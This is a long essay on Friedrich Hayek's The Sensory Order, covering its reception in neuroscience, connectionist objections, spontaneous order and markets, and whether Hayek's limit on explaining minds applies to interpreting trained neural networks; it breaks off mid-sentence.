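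Herbert Simon also praised Hayek, but for his economics. Simon was one of the founders of symbolic artificial intelligence, the rival school to connectionism. He wrote that nobody had characterised market mechanisms better, and that Hayek's defence of markets rested on the limits of what human beings can compute.

### Does the brain work this way?

Fuster is Hayek's strongest supporter among neuroscientists, and corresponded with him in the 1970s. In *From the Percept to the Mind*, a review of the collected edition, Fuster (2018) calls Hayek's account the most plausible available of how the cortex is organised for perception. His evidence is that experience strengthens some synapses and so forms specialised cortical networks, which he calls "cognits". These overlap, so one neuron can belong to many memories. They also form a hierarchy in the back of the cortex, where some areas handle a single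 sense and higher ones combine several senses or deal with the meanings of words. Fuster recognises Hayek's classes of classes in this hierarchy.

*Hayek in Today's Cognitive Neuroscience* (Fuster, 2011) lists further agreements between Hayek and modern neuroscience, including his views that perceiving is classifying and that memory shapes later perception. Most of these findings would also support Hebb, and Fuster credits both men with the principle of how cognits form. The findings show that the brain contains overlapping networks that change with experience, but they don't test Hayek's more distinctive claim about sensory qualities.

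Marsh reports that Fuster had some reservations about Hayek's theory. One was that it risked a "connective explosion", in which each impulse evokes others and activity could spread through the whole brain. Fuster later told Marsh that he had probably exaggerated the danger, since this happens only in epilepsy. Connections become sparser and weaker away from the centre of activity, and inhibitory neurons restrain the rest. This answers the objection, but it relies partly on inhibition, for which Hayek had no plausible rule.

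Edelman praised Hayek but also criticized him. Marsh reports that by 1987 Edelman thought both Hayek's and Hebb's models had a problem with their basic mechanism, because the firing they rely on is neither necessary nor sufficient to change a synapse. If he was right, Hayek's rule describes one influence on learning in the brain, not a general law. A more complicated rule might still produce the followings that Hayek's theory needs.

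Fuster thinks Hayek's account of action is incomplete. Hayek tried to bring movement into the sensory order through the signals that muscles send back to the brain. Fuster objects that this leaves out plans and concepts of action, which depend on a second hierarchy in the frontal lobes. He describes behaviour as a continuous cycle in which the back of the cortex processes sensory input, the frontal cortex selects an action, and the result of that action produces new sensory input. Hayek had suggested parts of this cycle, but how it works in the brain was still unknown when he wrote.

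Fuster also questions the book's last sentence, where Hayek writes that we shall never be able to say which physical events correspond to a particular mental event. He cites brain imaging showing that merely thinking of a plan of movement activates the same frontal networks as carrying it out. Hayek could accept this, because it is evidence about which networks take part in planning and is far from identifying the impulses behind one particular thought.

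Smith's main objection about the brain starts from Klüver's hope that psychologists could create new sensory qualities. Smith thinks this seems impossible, because the qualities people experience appear to be fixed for the species. He adds that Hayek cannot explain why people's minds are so alike or why newborn babies can do so much, and that the theory amounts to treating the mind as a blank slate. The blank slate charge is too strong, since Hayek accepted that animals inherit much of their wiring. However, his theory allows for inborn similarities without predicting them.

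### Can a network of this kind reason?

Smith also argues that Hayek cannot account for deliberate reasoning and leaves no room for a self that plans and controls what it does. Hayek's example of the hungry dog partly answers the point about planning, but it does not address logic. Smith thinks it misuses language to say that a nervous system "remembers" or "perceives", because only a whole person or animal does. That objection applies to much of neuroscience, not just to Hayek.

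The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known version of the objection about reasoning in 1988, as an argument against connectionists. People who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this the systematicity of thought. A symbolic program has it by design, because it represents chasing with one slot for the chaser and another for the chased, and any animal can go into either slot.

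Suppose a simple network has one unit for "dog", one for "cat" and one for "chase". "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" switch on the same three units, so the network cannot tell them apart. An engineer could represent the first sentence by adding units for "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased". The second sentence would need two more units, and nothing in the design ensures that the network will acquire them. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks therefore either leave systematicity unexplained or have it only because they implement a symbolic program.

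Rust (2011), in *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism*, argues that such objections apply to Hayek to the extent that he is a connectionist. Hayek's theory can partly answer them. It allows a network to classify relations as well as single impulses, and because dogs and cats have overlapping followings, some of what an animal learns about one will spread to the other. But Hayek almost entirely ignored the timing of impulses, so he cannot explain how a network would register which word came first. An animal that had only ever seen dogs chase cats might also lack the connections for cats chasing dogs.

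Language models now routinely distinguish such pairs of sentences, even with invented words in place of "dog" and "cat", so the claim that neural networks cannot do this in practice is no longer plausible. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why a mind that can think one of these thoughts can always think the other. That question is harder to dismiss, because training on a vast amount of text can produce the ability in a network without guaranteeing it in every case.

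*Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought" and argues that the conflict with connectionism is only apparent. It also identifies a "hard" form of the challenge that it says connectionist models still cannot meet. The progress so far does not straightforwardly support Hayek either, because language models receive information about word order and learn from corrected errors, and Hayek's network did neither.

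Another of Smith's objections is weaker now than when he made it in 1997. He wrote that engineers could train a network only if they fixed the set of possible classes in advance, and that a network trained on standard English speech would need retraining from scratch to handle a Welsh accent. Developers now often adapt a trained network with a modest amount of further training. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but it can combine them into answers that nobody listed beforehand.

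Rust also considers the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. A man who understands no Chinese sits alone in a room, receives Chinese characters and uses a rule book to send back suitable replies. Searle concludes that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. If an order can be complete and still leave out meaning, the argument threatens Hayek's view that a mind could be built from any materials arranged in the right order. A Hayekian would probably answer that the rule book lacks the connections with sight, touch, hunger and action that give a word its place in a human mind. That answer works better for an animal than for a model trained only on text, which also lacks those connections.

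### Was Hayek asking the same question?

After applying these objections to Hayek, Rust argues that they partly fail. He accepts that Hayek's mechanism resembles a connectionist one, but thinks commentators have "wrongly shoehorned" Hayek into the connectionist camp, because Hayek was asking a different question. Searle assumes a universe that consists entirely of physical particles, and asks how consciousness, language and free will can exist in it. Rust places Hayek's assumptions closer to those of Immanuel Kant, who argued that the mind supplies the forms in which we experience anything, so we know things only as they appear to us. Hayek seems to ask a question similar to Searle's when he writes that physics has removed sensory qualities from its picture of the world, but Rust considers this appearance misleading.

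Hayek's reluctance to use the word "real" and his view that all knowledge is theory fit this reading well. If physics is one more way of classifying events, it cannot simply serve as the foundation for an account of the mind. But he still assumed that a physical order exists apart from appearances, and he explained the mind by nerves that belong to that order.

Smith, too, sees some Kant in Hayek, but only in his account of the senses. He finds nothing in Hayek to suggest that the objects of physics and neurology are products of how scientists classify. Marsh takes a position in between and calls Hayek a "conceptual realist". On this view, our concepts do not create the world but determine what we can notice in it, just as the mesh of a net determines which of the fish in the sea we catch.

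If Rust is right, it is a mistake to credit Hayek with the philosophical programme of later connectionists, or to blame him for its failures. He could still have had an early idea of the mechanism, because two people can propose the same mechanism for different reasons.

### Did the theory serve his economics?

Pasquinelli, a philosopher of technology, accepts that Hayek was early, and considers *The Sensory Order* far more advanced than the theory behind symbolic artificial intelligence, which its supporters date to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. He criticizes Hayek on political grounds, arguing that he used the theory of mind to support an ideological view of the market. Pasquinelli reconstructs the argument backwards, from the economics to the psychology. In his view, if each mind classifies the world in its own way, connectionism can be used to justify explaining society through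 individuals and their limited knowledge.

Pasquinelli returned to the subject in his 2023 book *The Eye of the Master*. An excerpt, *'The market is a computer'*, connects Hayek's theory of mind with debates about what computers could do in a market economy. New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* discusses the book's history of connectionism in the context of Marx's ideas about labour and machines. In a March 2026 paper, Pasquinelli says openly that any history of technology is also an exercise in political synthesis.

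Hayek had no economic theory to defend when he wrote the 1920 draft, so his economics cannot have been the source of the basic theory. But a weaker version of Pasquinelli's argument still fits the dates. Questions about social theory brought Hayek back to the manuscript the year after his political book *The Road to Serfdom* appeared, so he could have first held the theory for one reason and later found another use for it.

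Feser, in a passage that Marsh quotes, doubts that Hayek's psychology supports his economics. He thinks that people who call The Sensory Order the foundation of Hayek's economics usually rely on little more than the fact that Hayek described both minds and economies as complex and unpredictable. Feser adds that Hayek would have said the same of the weather, and nobody regards meteorology as the foundation of his economics. Marsh replies that this overlooks what is distinctive about minds in Hayek's theory, which is that they classify things, adapt, and always live among other minds. Marsh admits, though, that Hayek's having a connectionist theory of mind does not show that he logically connected it with his theory of society.

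## Did Hayek think of the mind itself as a spontaneous order?

By the 1970s, Hayek regarded the mind as a spontaneous order, meaning one that arises from elements that follow rules, without anyone arranging them. His main example was the market, but nobody arranges the nerve connections in *The Sensory Order* either. He defined spontaneous order so broadly, however, that a crystal also qualifies.

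### Grown orders and made orders

In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek starts by defining order in general. A collection of things has an order when someone who knows part of it can form expectations about the rest that are likely to be correct. For example, a newcomer to a city soon learns to expect the baker to have bread in the morning.

Hayek distinguishes two kinds of order, although people tend to assume that every order was planned. In a made order, or *taxis* (a Greek word for arrangements such as an army's order of battle), someone puts the elements in their places or directs their movements. In a grown or spontaneous order, which he also calls a *kosmos*, each element responds to its own surroundings according to certain rules, and these responses together produce the overall pattern.

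A chemist can only make a crystal by creating conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves, such as by letting salt water evaporate slowly, because she cannot put each atom in its place. The regular behaviour of the atoms determines the crystal's general character, but its exact form also depends on where they started and on their surroundings as it grew. Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, pointed out that she cannot fix the size or position of the individual crystals either. Iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet are similar. Anyone can predict the general shape of the chains they will form, but not the exact curves, because those depend on the weight and roughness of every filing.

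A made order can be no more complex than its maker can survey, whereas a spontaneous order can involve more facts than any brain could hold. A spontaneous order often consists of abstract relations that people have to work out, and those relations can persist while every element changes. Hayek thought the most important difference was that a spontaneous order has no purpose, since nobody made it for one. He preferred to speak of its function.

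The elements do not need to know the rules they follow. An iron filing follows rules only in the sense that it behaves regularly. But not every regularity produces an order. The molecules of a gas move in a perfectly regular way and end up in complete disorder, and people could not form a society if each of them fled on meeting another.

Someone who can change the rules of a spontaneous order can change its general character, but not its detail. Hayek thought this both extended and limited our powers. People who give up control of the detail can bring about orders far more complex than any they could arrange piece by piece.

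### Can somebody design the rules?

Hayek distinguished the origin of an order from the origin of its rules, so he could call an order spontaneous even if people had designed some of its rules. People usually begin with rules that have grown up by custom and later improve some of them deliberately. He added that it is "at least conceivable" that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on designed rules. It would still be spontaneous because its particular content would depend on circumstances that the designer could not know.

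Suppose a town council sets up a weekly market and designs all its rules, covering opening hours, weights and measures, and what happens when a trader breaks a contract (the example is not Hayek's). The council does not decide who will sell leeks to whom, or at what price. If it gave each trader a list of customers and quantities, it would be running an organisation, Hayek's word for a made order among people.

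Hayek distinguished the rules of a spontaneous order from those of an organisation. The rules of a spontaneous order must not depend on any common purpose, and they must apply to whole classes of people whom the rule-maker does not know by name. The rules of an organisation fill in the details of assigned tasks. The difference becomes small in the largest organisations, where the leaders may decide little more than the general aim and each person's function. These leaders also rely on knowledge that other people have and they don't, so a leader's ignorance of the details is not enough to make an order spontaneous. It also matters whether somebody has set an aim for the whole, as people do when they choose an objective for training an artificial network.

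Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, argues that Hayek's preference for institutions that grow spontaneously complements his wish for a designed constitution. Many commentators have thought the two views inconsistent. Hayek's remark about designed rules supports Servant's reading, because a constitution can supply rules without determining what people do under them.

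A harder objection, from an essay in Cato Unbound, is that an observer could classify almost any order as made or spontaneous by including more or less of its history. The American Constitution looks like a deliberate construction up close, but like the product of a spontaneous order when set against the history of Anglo-American common law. Even a bureaucrat's plan draws on past experience. Hayek could reply that what matters is whether anyone arranged the elements, not where that person's ideas came from. On that test, the text of the Constitution is a made order even if its drafters borrowed every clause, while the society that lives under it is not.

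### What Hayek said about the mind

In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek usually writes of "the mental order" or "the order of sensory qualities". These terms describe what a mind is without implying how it arises. He explains how it arises in his account of the map, in which experience gradually forms the connections and nobody decides where they go. He also writes, in a passage that Marsh quotes, that regularities like those in the world around us can build up an order like the one that constitutes our mind. The main ingredients of a spontaneous order are therefore already in the 1952 book. But Hayek did not present it as a companion to his economics. He says in the preface that it has little connection with whatever competence he may have in another field.

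In the 1960s Hayek began to describe the mind in terms of rules. "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility" (1962) discusses rules that people follow, but cannot put into words, when they speak or recognise what someone else is doing. In "Kinds of Order in Society" (1964), Hayek wrote that what we call a man's intelligence is largely a system of rules that operate on him without his knowing them.

"The Primacy of the Abstract", which Smith quotes from a 1978 collection, applies the idea to perception. Hayek argues that a mind needs abstractions before it can perceive particular things. To see one particular apple, it must already be able to sort things by colour, shape, distance and much else, so the detail it perceives in the apple is a product of abstractions. This reverses the usual view that we first perceive particular things and then form abstract ideas by leaving out details.

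These rules belong to two levels. Nerve cells follow the rule that cells active together become connected, and if the mind is a spontaneous order, rules of this kind produce it. A person who speaks grammatically follows another kind of rule, which the network has acquired. Rules of this second kind matter more for Hayek's social theory, because they help make people's behaviour regular enough for a society to form.

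Hayek's plainest statement about the mind comes in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where he writes that the idea of spontaneous order is particularly important in "the realms of life, mind and society". He says all three contain grown structures that could become so complex only because spontaneous ordering forces produced them. He then discusses society without explaining how the mind fits the definition.

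### How well does the mind fit?

The mind fits Hayek's description of a spontaneous order quite well. Its elements are neurons, which respond to the impulses that reach them without knowing the rules they follow. The order is abstract and survives when particular connections change. Its details depend on the history of the animal and its species. The brain helps to keep the animal alive, but this is a function in Hayek's sense, not a purpose given to it by a maker.

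Hayek treats whole organisms as spontaneous orders, so the mind can count as one even though many neural connections are inborn. It makes no difference whether a connection comes from the individual's experience or from evolution.

The passage about life, mind and society is puzzling because Hayek also contrasts the mind with spontaneous order. He says that a social order uses the knowledge of all its members without anyone concentrating that knowledge in a single mind or coordinating it deliberately, as a mind does. The mind is thus a grown order that also creates made orders. These claims are compatible if a person's ability to plan developed without a plan. For example, an architect can design a house without having designed the network in her head that lets her do so.

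However, this result is modest because the definition is so broad. Livers and snowflakes are also spontaneous orders, so classing the mind with the market does not show that the mind works like a market.

### Impulses and prices

In 1945, the year he began work on the book, Hayek published "The Use of Knowledge in Society", an article on how markets use knowledge. Smith quotes its description of what happens when a raw material becomes scarce. Tens of thousands of people start using it more sparingly, although hardly any of them know the cause and nobody has ordered them to. They respond only to the price, much as an engineer watches the hands of a few dials.

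Suppose three factories use tin, and that a kilo is worth up to £14 to the first, £12 to the second and £10 to the third (the figures are not Hayek's). The price is £9, so all three buy it. Then a mine floods, the price rises to £11, and the third factory switches to aluminium. Its manager does not have to know about the flood. Similarly, a neuron fires if the impulses that reach it are strong enough in total, whatever caused them.

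The manager would do the same if the cause were a strike at the mine, a new tax, or a fashion for tin jewellery. These events have little in common except that they raise the price of tin. Because the market responds to them all in the same way, it classifies them in Hayek's sense, as a brain does.

The table sets out how far the comparison goes.

| | Brain, in Hayek's theory | Market |
|---|---|---|
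| What each element responds to | Impulses from other neurons | Prices and local conditions |
| Central overseer | None | None |
| How the whole adapts | Connections form between neurons that are active together | People change what they buy, make and sell |
| Where the knowledge is | In the pattern of connections | In many separate people, with prices linking them |
| Purposes of the elements | None | Each person has several |
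| Whom the order serves | One animal | Many people with different aims |
| Prices and property | None | Both |

In "The Sensory Order after 25 Years" (1982), Hayek himself compared the mind to capital, not to a market. He describes a continuous stream of impulses in which the significance of each depends on its place in the pattern of channels. He likens this stream to "a stock of capital being nourished by inputs" that continuously gives outputs. A brewery's stock of beer is a simple example, though not one Hayek used. Barley and hops go in and barrels come out, while the beer in between is always changing. The contribution of the liquid in each tank depends on its stage in the process.

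The comparison fits Hayek's idea of the model, in which a new signal mainly adjusts activity that is already under way. It also shows how an order can last while its contents change. But it does not show that the order is spontaneous, because a brewer can plan her whole stock. To show that, he would have had to compare the mind with the capital of an entire economy, which nobody plans.

### What neurons and traders do not share

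The £14, £12 and £10 in the tin example come from what the three factories plan to do. A neuron has a threshold, but the threshold doesn't come from a plan. Hayek writes in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that the main advantage of a spontaneous social order is that people can use their own knowledge for their own purposes. Neurons have neither knowledge nor purposes of their own, so this advantage has no counterpart in the brain.

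Hayek's argument against interfering in markets therefore does not carry over to the mind. He held that an isolated command to particular members of a spontaneous order can only disrupt the order, because the authority does not know the facts and purposes to which those members are adjusting. A surgeon can sometimes relieve epilepsy by removing the small area of the brain where the seizures start. She does not know what most of the neurons there were doing, but they have no plans for her to override, and she can judge the result by how the patient fares. An intervention in a market cannot be judged this way, because there is no single person whose welfare would show whether it succeeded.

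Markets also correct mistakes in a way that Hayek's network does not. A firm that makes too many umbrellas loses money, which gives its owner a reason to change production and shows which way to change it. Hayek's account of error is less complete for the brain, because he left open which connections should change.

Smith sees another difference between the market order and the mind. The market order is an unintended result of people's intentional actions, but the mind cannot have begun that way, because intending anything already requires a mind. On this argument, the mind does not fit one common description of spontaneous order, "the result of human action but not of human design", though it could still fit Hayek's wider definition, which also covers crystals and organisms.

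### Does either theory depend on the other?

Thomas McQuade and William Butos have compared the two orders at the greatest length. Marsh reports that they regard brains and some social systems as adaptive classifying systems. The components of such a system interact in ways that sort incoming stimuli, and this sorting can change how the components behave, so the system adapts to its surroundings. The only resemblance McQuade and Butos claim between people and neurons is that both can form patterns of interaction that can change.

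McQuade (2010), in *Science and The Sensory Order*, extends the idea to science. He treats science as a system that adapts by classifying the phenomena it is sensitive to, and argues that scientific knowledge is more than the sum of individual scientists' contributions. *Reflecting upon knowledge* (2010) makes a similar case for Hayek's work as a whole, finding the same kind of self-ordering adaptation in his theories of mind and society.

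Marsh worries that if the same process can occur in neurons and in people, McQuade and Butos may be assuming functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. The philosopher Ned Block tested that view by imagining each person in China playing the part of one neuron, and he found it implausible that the nation as a whole would then have experiences. The problem is more serious for Hayek, who held that a mind consists entirely of its order and could be built from other materials. If a society had exactly the order of a mind, his theory would imply that it was one. Yet Marsh notes that Hayek stopped well short of calling society a super-brain. This was consistent with his theory because mind and society share only a few general features, far less than the exact match he required between the neural and sensory orders.

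Marsh also asks whether Hayek's theory of mind entails his theory of society, or whether the theory of society presupposes the theory of mind. He finds the two closely related but does not establish that either follows logically from the other. There are good reasons to doubt both claims. Someone could accept everything in *The Sensory Order* and still believe that a planning office with enough reports could run an economy. Hayek's account of prices requires people who know different things and respond to incentives, but it does not require their minds to be connectionist networks. Herbert Simon, for example, admired that account without being a connectionist.

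Marsh suggests that mind and society are connected in practice, because people use their surroundings to store what they do not keep in their heads. He compares this with termites, which the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé studied in the 1950s. Termites coordinate their building through traces that other termites leave, without a plan or a leader. Marsh thinks customs and prices similarly let people draw on what others have learned. His account describes how minds and societies affect each other, and it could be true even if their internal workings were quite different.

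Other readers link the two theories through the problem they both address. Viktor Vanberg, who edited the 2017 collection of Hayek's psychological writings, names the "knowledge problem" in the title of his introduction as the theme that integrates all of Hayek's work. *An institutional solution for a cognitive problem* (2010) also finds this theme throughout Hayek's work, along with strong parallels between his theories of mind and of institutions. In Hayek's social theory, the problem is how an order can use knowledge that nobody possesses as a whole.

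The theme suits the later Hayek better than the student who wrote the 1920 draft, who was asking where sensory qualities come from. It also takes a different form in his theories of markets and the mind. People in a market already have the relevant knowledge. A farmer knows her soil and a shopkeeper knows his customers, but no planner could gather all of this knowledge in time. Individual neurons, however, know nothing, and a brain has knowledge only once connections have formed between them.

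## Does Hayek's limit on explaining minds apply to people who study a trained network?

In the last chapter of *The Sensory Order*, Hayek argues that no human brain will ever explain in detail how a human brain works, however much scientists learn about nerves. A large trained network also has a vast number of connections shaped by past examples, so the people who study one might face the same limit.

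### What Hayek counted as an explanation

For Hayek, explaining an event means forming a model of it in the brain, by which he means a pattern of impulses running through the map. The parts of the model stand for classes of events. Someone with such a model can say which elements of a situation the result depended on, and how the result would change if one of them were different. Explaining is therefore a form of classifying in which the brain sorts many events together instead of one by one.

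An explanation deals in classes, so it covers only what the members of a class have in common. Many people, for example, can give what Hayek calls an "explanation of the principle" of a clock. They know how a mechanism can turn a pair of hands at constant speeds, but they can't work out from that where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. Explaining the principle and explaining the detail differ in degree, and a clockmaker can usually add as much detail to her model as she needs.

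Hayek saw two reasons why adding detail to an explanation might fail. The first is a practical limit. Physicists know how waves form and travel, but they will probably never predict the shape of the wave at one spot in the ocean at one moment, because too many variables affect it. Hayek hoped that people could keep pushing back such limits. He called the second limit absolute because it comes from the brain that does the explaining.

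### Why the explainer must be more complex

Hayek's argument for the absolute limit depends on how he measures complexity. He measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a sorting apparatus's complexity by the number of different kinds of object it has to tell apart.

Suppose a machine sorts stones by three yes-or-no properties: heavy, smooth and dark (the example is not Hayek's). A stone can belong to at most three classes, but the machine has to respond in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different ways. With ten properties, a stone can belong to at most 10 classes, and the machine needs 1,024 different responses. Hayek's printed formula gives a somewhat larger number, which doesn't affect his point. Properties with more than two values also widen the gap. If each stone has one of five sizes, one of five colours and one of five shapes, it belongs to three classes, and the machine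 has to tell 125 kinds apart.

Hayek concludes that a sorting apparatus must always be more complex than the things it sorts. Forming a model requires even more complexity, because the model has to represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the present one. An explainer can therefore explain in detail only things less complex than itself. This means that no brain can explain in detail its own workings or those of an equally complex brain, though a more complex brain might explain ours.

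Hayek illustrates this limit with a calculating machine whose highest number is 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to add two different numbers and get that total, and 499,999,999 ways to get 999,999,998. These two totals alone account for 999,999,999 sums, so the machine cannot show how many different calculations it can perform. The same is true of a machine that counts only up to 9. It can perform 25 additions of two different numbers, from 0 + 1 to 4 + 5, but it cannot show the number 25.

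Hayek also argues that scientists could not get round the limit by explaining just one mental process. In his theory, each process is defined by its relations to all the others, so fully explaining one would require explaining them all. He concludes that people will always have to describe one another with words like "want" and "believe", and can never replace these with statements about nerves. Hayek calls this a practical dualism, though he did not think that minds are made of anything special. Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego*, calls the argument anti-naturalistic, although Hayek otherwise seems to treat the mind as a part of nature.

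The limit applies only when the brain itself does the classifying. Hayek thought it logically possible that people who knew the principle on which a brain works could build a machine that fully reproduced a brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. Like the builders of a calculating machine, they would know the machine's principles but not the answers it would give. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* attributes to Hayek a stronger claim than he made in 1952, that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind.

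### From brains to complex phenomena

In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), Hayek extended the idea from minds to other subjects. He complained that discussions of scientific method were based almost entirely on classical physics, and suggested that some of its procedures might not suit every science. By the time he wrote "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), he had generalized the limit to sciences that deal with many interacting elements, including economics and evolutionary biology.

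Such sciences, he argued, often have to settle for "pattern predictions". The equation *y* = *ax* + *b* is a simple example, though not one of his. Without the values of *a* and *b*, we can predict that all the points will lie on a straight line, but not where any particular point will lie. A curve would prove the prediction wrong. Hayek's own examples include the equations that the economist Léon Walras used to relate all the prices and quantities in an economy. If economists had all the data these equations need, they could calculate every price, but Walras's followers thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could get all the data.

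This argument differs from the one in *The Sensory Order*. An economist fails to predict prices because she lacks the data, not because her brain is less complex than the economy. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* calls this the data problem and finds a separate theory problem implicit in Hayek's work. A farmer who knows that her harvest depends on rain, heat and soil but has no measurements of them has a data problem. If she hasn't considered that insects also affect the harvest, she has a theory problem, and perfect measurements of rain, heat and soil will not solve it. The paper also describes a case that matters for neural networks, in which a scientist has many observations but doesn't know what they mean for her theory. She can predict more as she works out which variable each observation belongs to.

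### Counting states and describing rules

The central comparison in Hayek's argument is uneven. For the object, he counts the classes it belongs to, but for the apparatus, he counts all the different things it could ever have to sort. An object made of many parts can also be in many different states, and a fair comparison would count those too.

A system of *n* on-off units has 2ⁿ possible states. Each extra unit doubles the number of states, because every earlier state can occur with the new unit on or off.

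| Units | Possible states | Yes-or-no answers needed to record one state | Weights, if every unit connects to every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 400 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 300 | 90,000 |

A device with 300 on-off parts can represent the present state of another such device exactly by matching it part for part, so the task takes 300 parts rather than 2³⁰⁰. This would leave the device no parts free for any other task. Hayek is therefore right that an explainer needs spare capacity, but it needs far less than his way of counting suggests.

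Hayek could reply that an explanation has to cover what will follow from every state the device might be in, as well as its present state. Nobody can write down a complete list for 300 units or hold it in mind, because it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

But a regular system can be explained without a list. Suppose the 300 units form a ring, and at each clock tick every unit takes on the state of its left-hand neighbour. This rule determines what follows each of the 2³⁰⁰ states. Anyone who knows it can explain the ring in full detail, even though their brain could not hold even a tiny fraction of the list.

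Most possible lists have no such short description. There are 2ᵏ strings of *k* binary digits, but too few shorter strings to give each one a shorter description. Whatever the code, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. If a system's behaviour followed an arbitrary list, the list itself would be about the best description anyone could have.

An artificial network lies between the ring and the arbitrary list. The last column of the table shows that 90,000 weights, together with a threshold for each unit, determine what 300 connected units will do from any of their states. This description is far shorter than the full list, but 90,000 numbers are still too many for a person to take in. Whether people can explain a network therefore depends much less on its complexity, in Hayek's sense, than on whether its weights contain regularities that someone can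 state briefly.

Even the calculating machine is easier to explain than Hayek's figures suggest. It can perform exactly 500,000,000 × 500,000,000 additions of two different numbers, just as the small machine can perform 5 × 5. A person can work out this total in a moment. The large machine could help her by multiplying 5 by 5, and she could then write the sixteen zeros on paper.

### A machine that carries its own blueprint

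A simpler argument for Hayek's conclusion is that a machine can't contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to avoid this regress when he designed a machine that builds a copy of itself.

His machine has a stored description and three working parts: a constructor that can build any machine from a description of it, a copier that can duplicate any description, and a controller that directs the other two. The stored description covers the three parts but not itself. To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the constructor build a new set of parts from the description. It then has the copier duplicate the description without interpreting it, and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which is now the same as the old one, description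 included. The regress never starts, because the machine uses the same description once as instructions and once as something to copy.

A system can therefore contain a complete account of its own design, and living cells do something similar with DNA. Hayek later recalled meeting von Neumann at a party and finding that they had been thinking along similar lines. But von Neumann's automaton does not refute Hayek's argument, because predicting what a design will do is much harder than copying it, which a bacterium does with its DNA without explaining anything.

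A real limit does remain on predicting oneself. Suppose a machine has to announce whether a lamp will be on or off in a minute, and its builder has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the machine announces. The machine will always be wrong, however complex it is. But a second machine of the same design could predict the lamp correctly by running through the same steps, as long as the first never received its forecast. Hayek treated explaining oneself and explaining an equal as the same problem, but his conclusion is much more secure for a mind that tries to predict itself than for a mind that studies another.

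Hayek occasionally connected his limit with the theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove every true statement about numbers. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, argues that the connection is an analogy or a metaphor. That seems right, since Gödel's theorem is about proof and Hayek's argument is about how much a brain can represent. Van Den Hauwe also finds it highly questionable to read Hayek's theory as anti-mechanistic, and Hayek's willingness to imagine a machine that reproduces a brain supports that doubt.

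### Dividing the work

Hayek's claim that scientists cannot explain one mental process without explaining all the others follows from his view that relations make each process what it is. But some relations matter much more than others. Earlier in the book, he says that prediction is possible only because events in the world do not all depend significantly on one another. People can therefore isolate a nearly self-contained part of the world and ignore the rest. He calls this "no more than a fortunate accident". If brains and trained networks also have nearly self-contained parts, scientists can explain those parts separately and accept a small error for what they leave out. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, because Hayek's argument cannot settle the question.

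Hayek's explainer is a single brain, but researchers work in teams, write things down and use computers. A team is not one mind by his standards, because he thought that all the conscious events in a mind belong to a single connected order, and one researcher's memories are not connected in this way to another's. But a team is still an apparatus of classification, and it can distinguish more things than any of its members can. If an explainer needs to be more complex than what it explains, a large team with computers might be complex enough to explain one brain.

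However, no member of the team would have the whole explanation in her head. Similarly, no engineer knows every part of an airliner in detail, but somebody understands each part, and that is good enough for repairing it. Hayek would probably say the team had produced something like the machine he allowed for, which gives correct predictions that no individual can follow from beginning to end.

### A brain that anyone can copy

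In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that in fields such as economics, the events scientists want to explain can be only partly measured. Someone who has the files of a trained network doesn't have this problem, because she can read every weight and record the activity of every unit. She can run the network again on the same input, with the same random choices, and get the same result apart from small rounding differences. She can also change one unit, leave the rest alone and see what happens, which no brain surgeon can do.

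She also knows the basic rules, because people wrote the program that passes activity from one unit to the next. She can predict what the network will do with a given input just by running a copy. Hayek thought this kind of prediction by machine was possible, although nobody can do it for a brain.

A correct prediction from a copy is still not an explanation in Hayek's sense, because it does not show the researcher which elements the result depended on. She has all the detail but not the principle, the opposite of someone who understands clocks in general. Her difficulty is most like that of the scientist in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* who has plenty of observations but no interpretation of most of them.

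People who study a trained network probably meet Hayek's condition that the explainer be more complex than the object. By common estimates, a human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, while the largest language models with published sizes have trillions of weights at most. The comparison is crude, since synapses and weights are different things and nobody can devote a whole brain to one network. Still, it shows that Hayek's argument gives no reason to expect failure with the networks people have studied most closely, which are far smaller.

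An experiment at OpenAI comes close to testing whether being more complex than a network is enough to explain it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and the researchers scored the predictions, with 1 for a perfect match. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, about a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4 usually failed to explain the neurons well, even though it is far more complex than GPT-2. One likely reason is that a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated tasks, so no short phrase describes it.

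### What researchers have explained

Researchers have explained some small networks almost completely. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that had learned to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so there were 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network could in principle have memorised all the answers. Instead, it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to combine angles with rules from school trigonometry, such as

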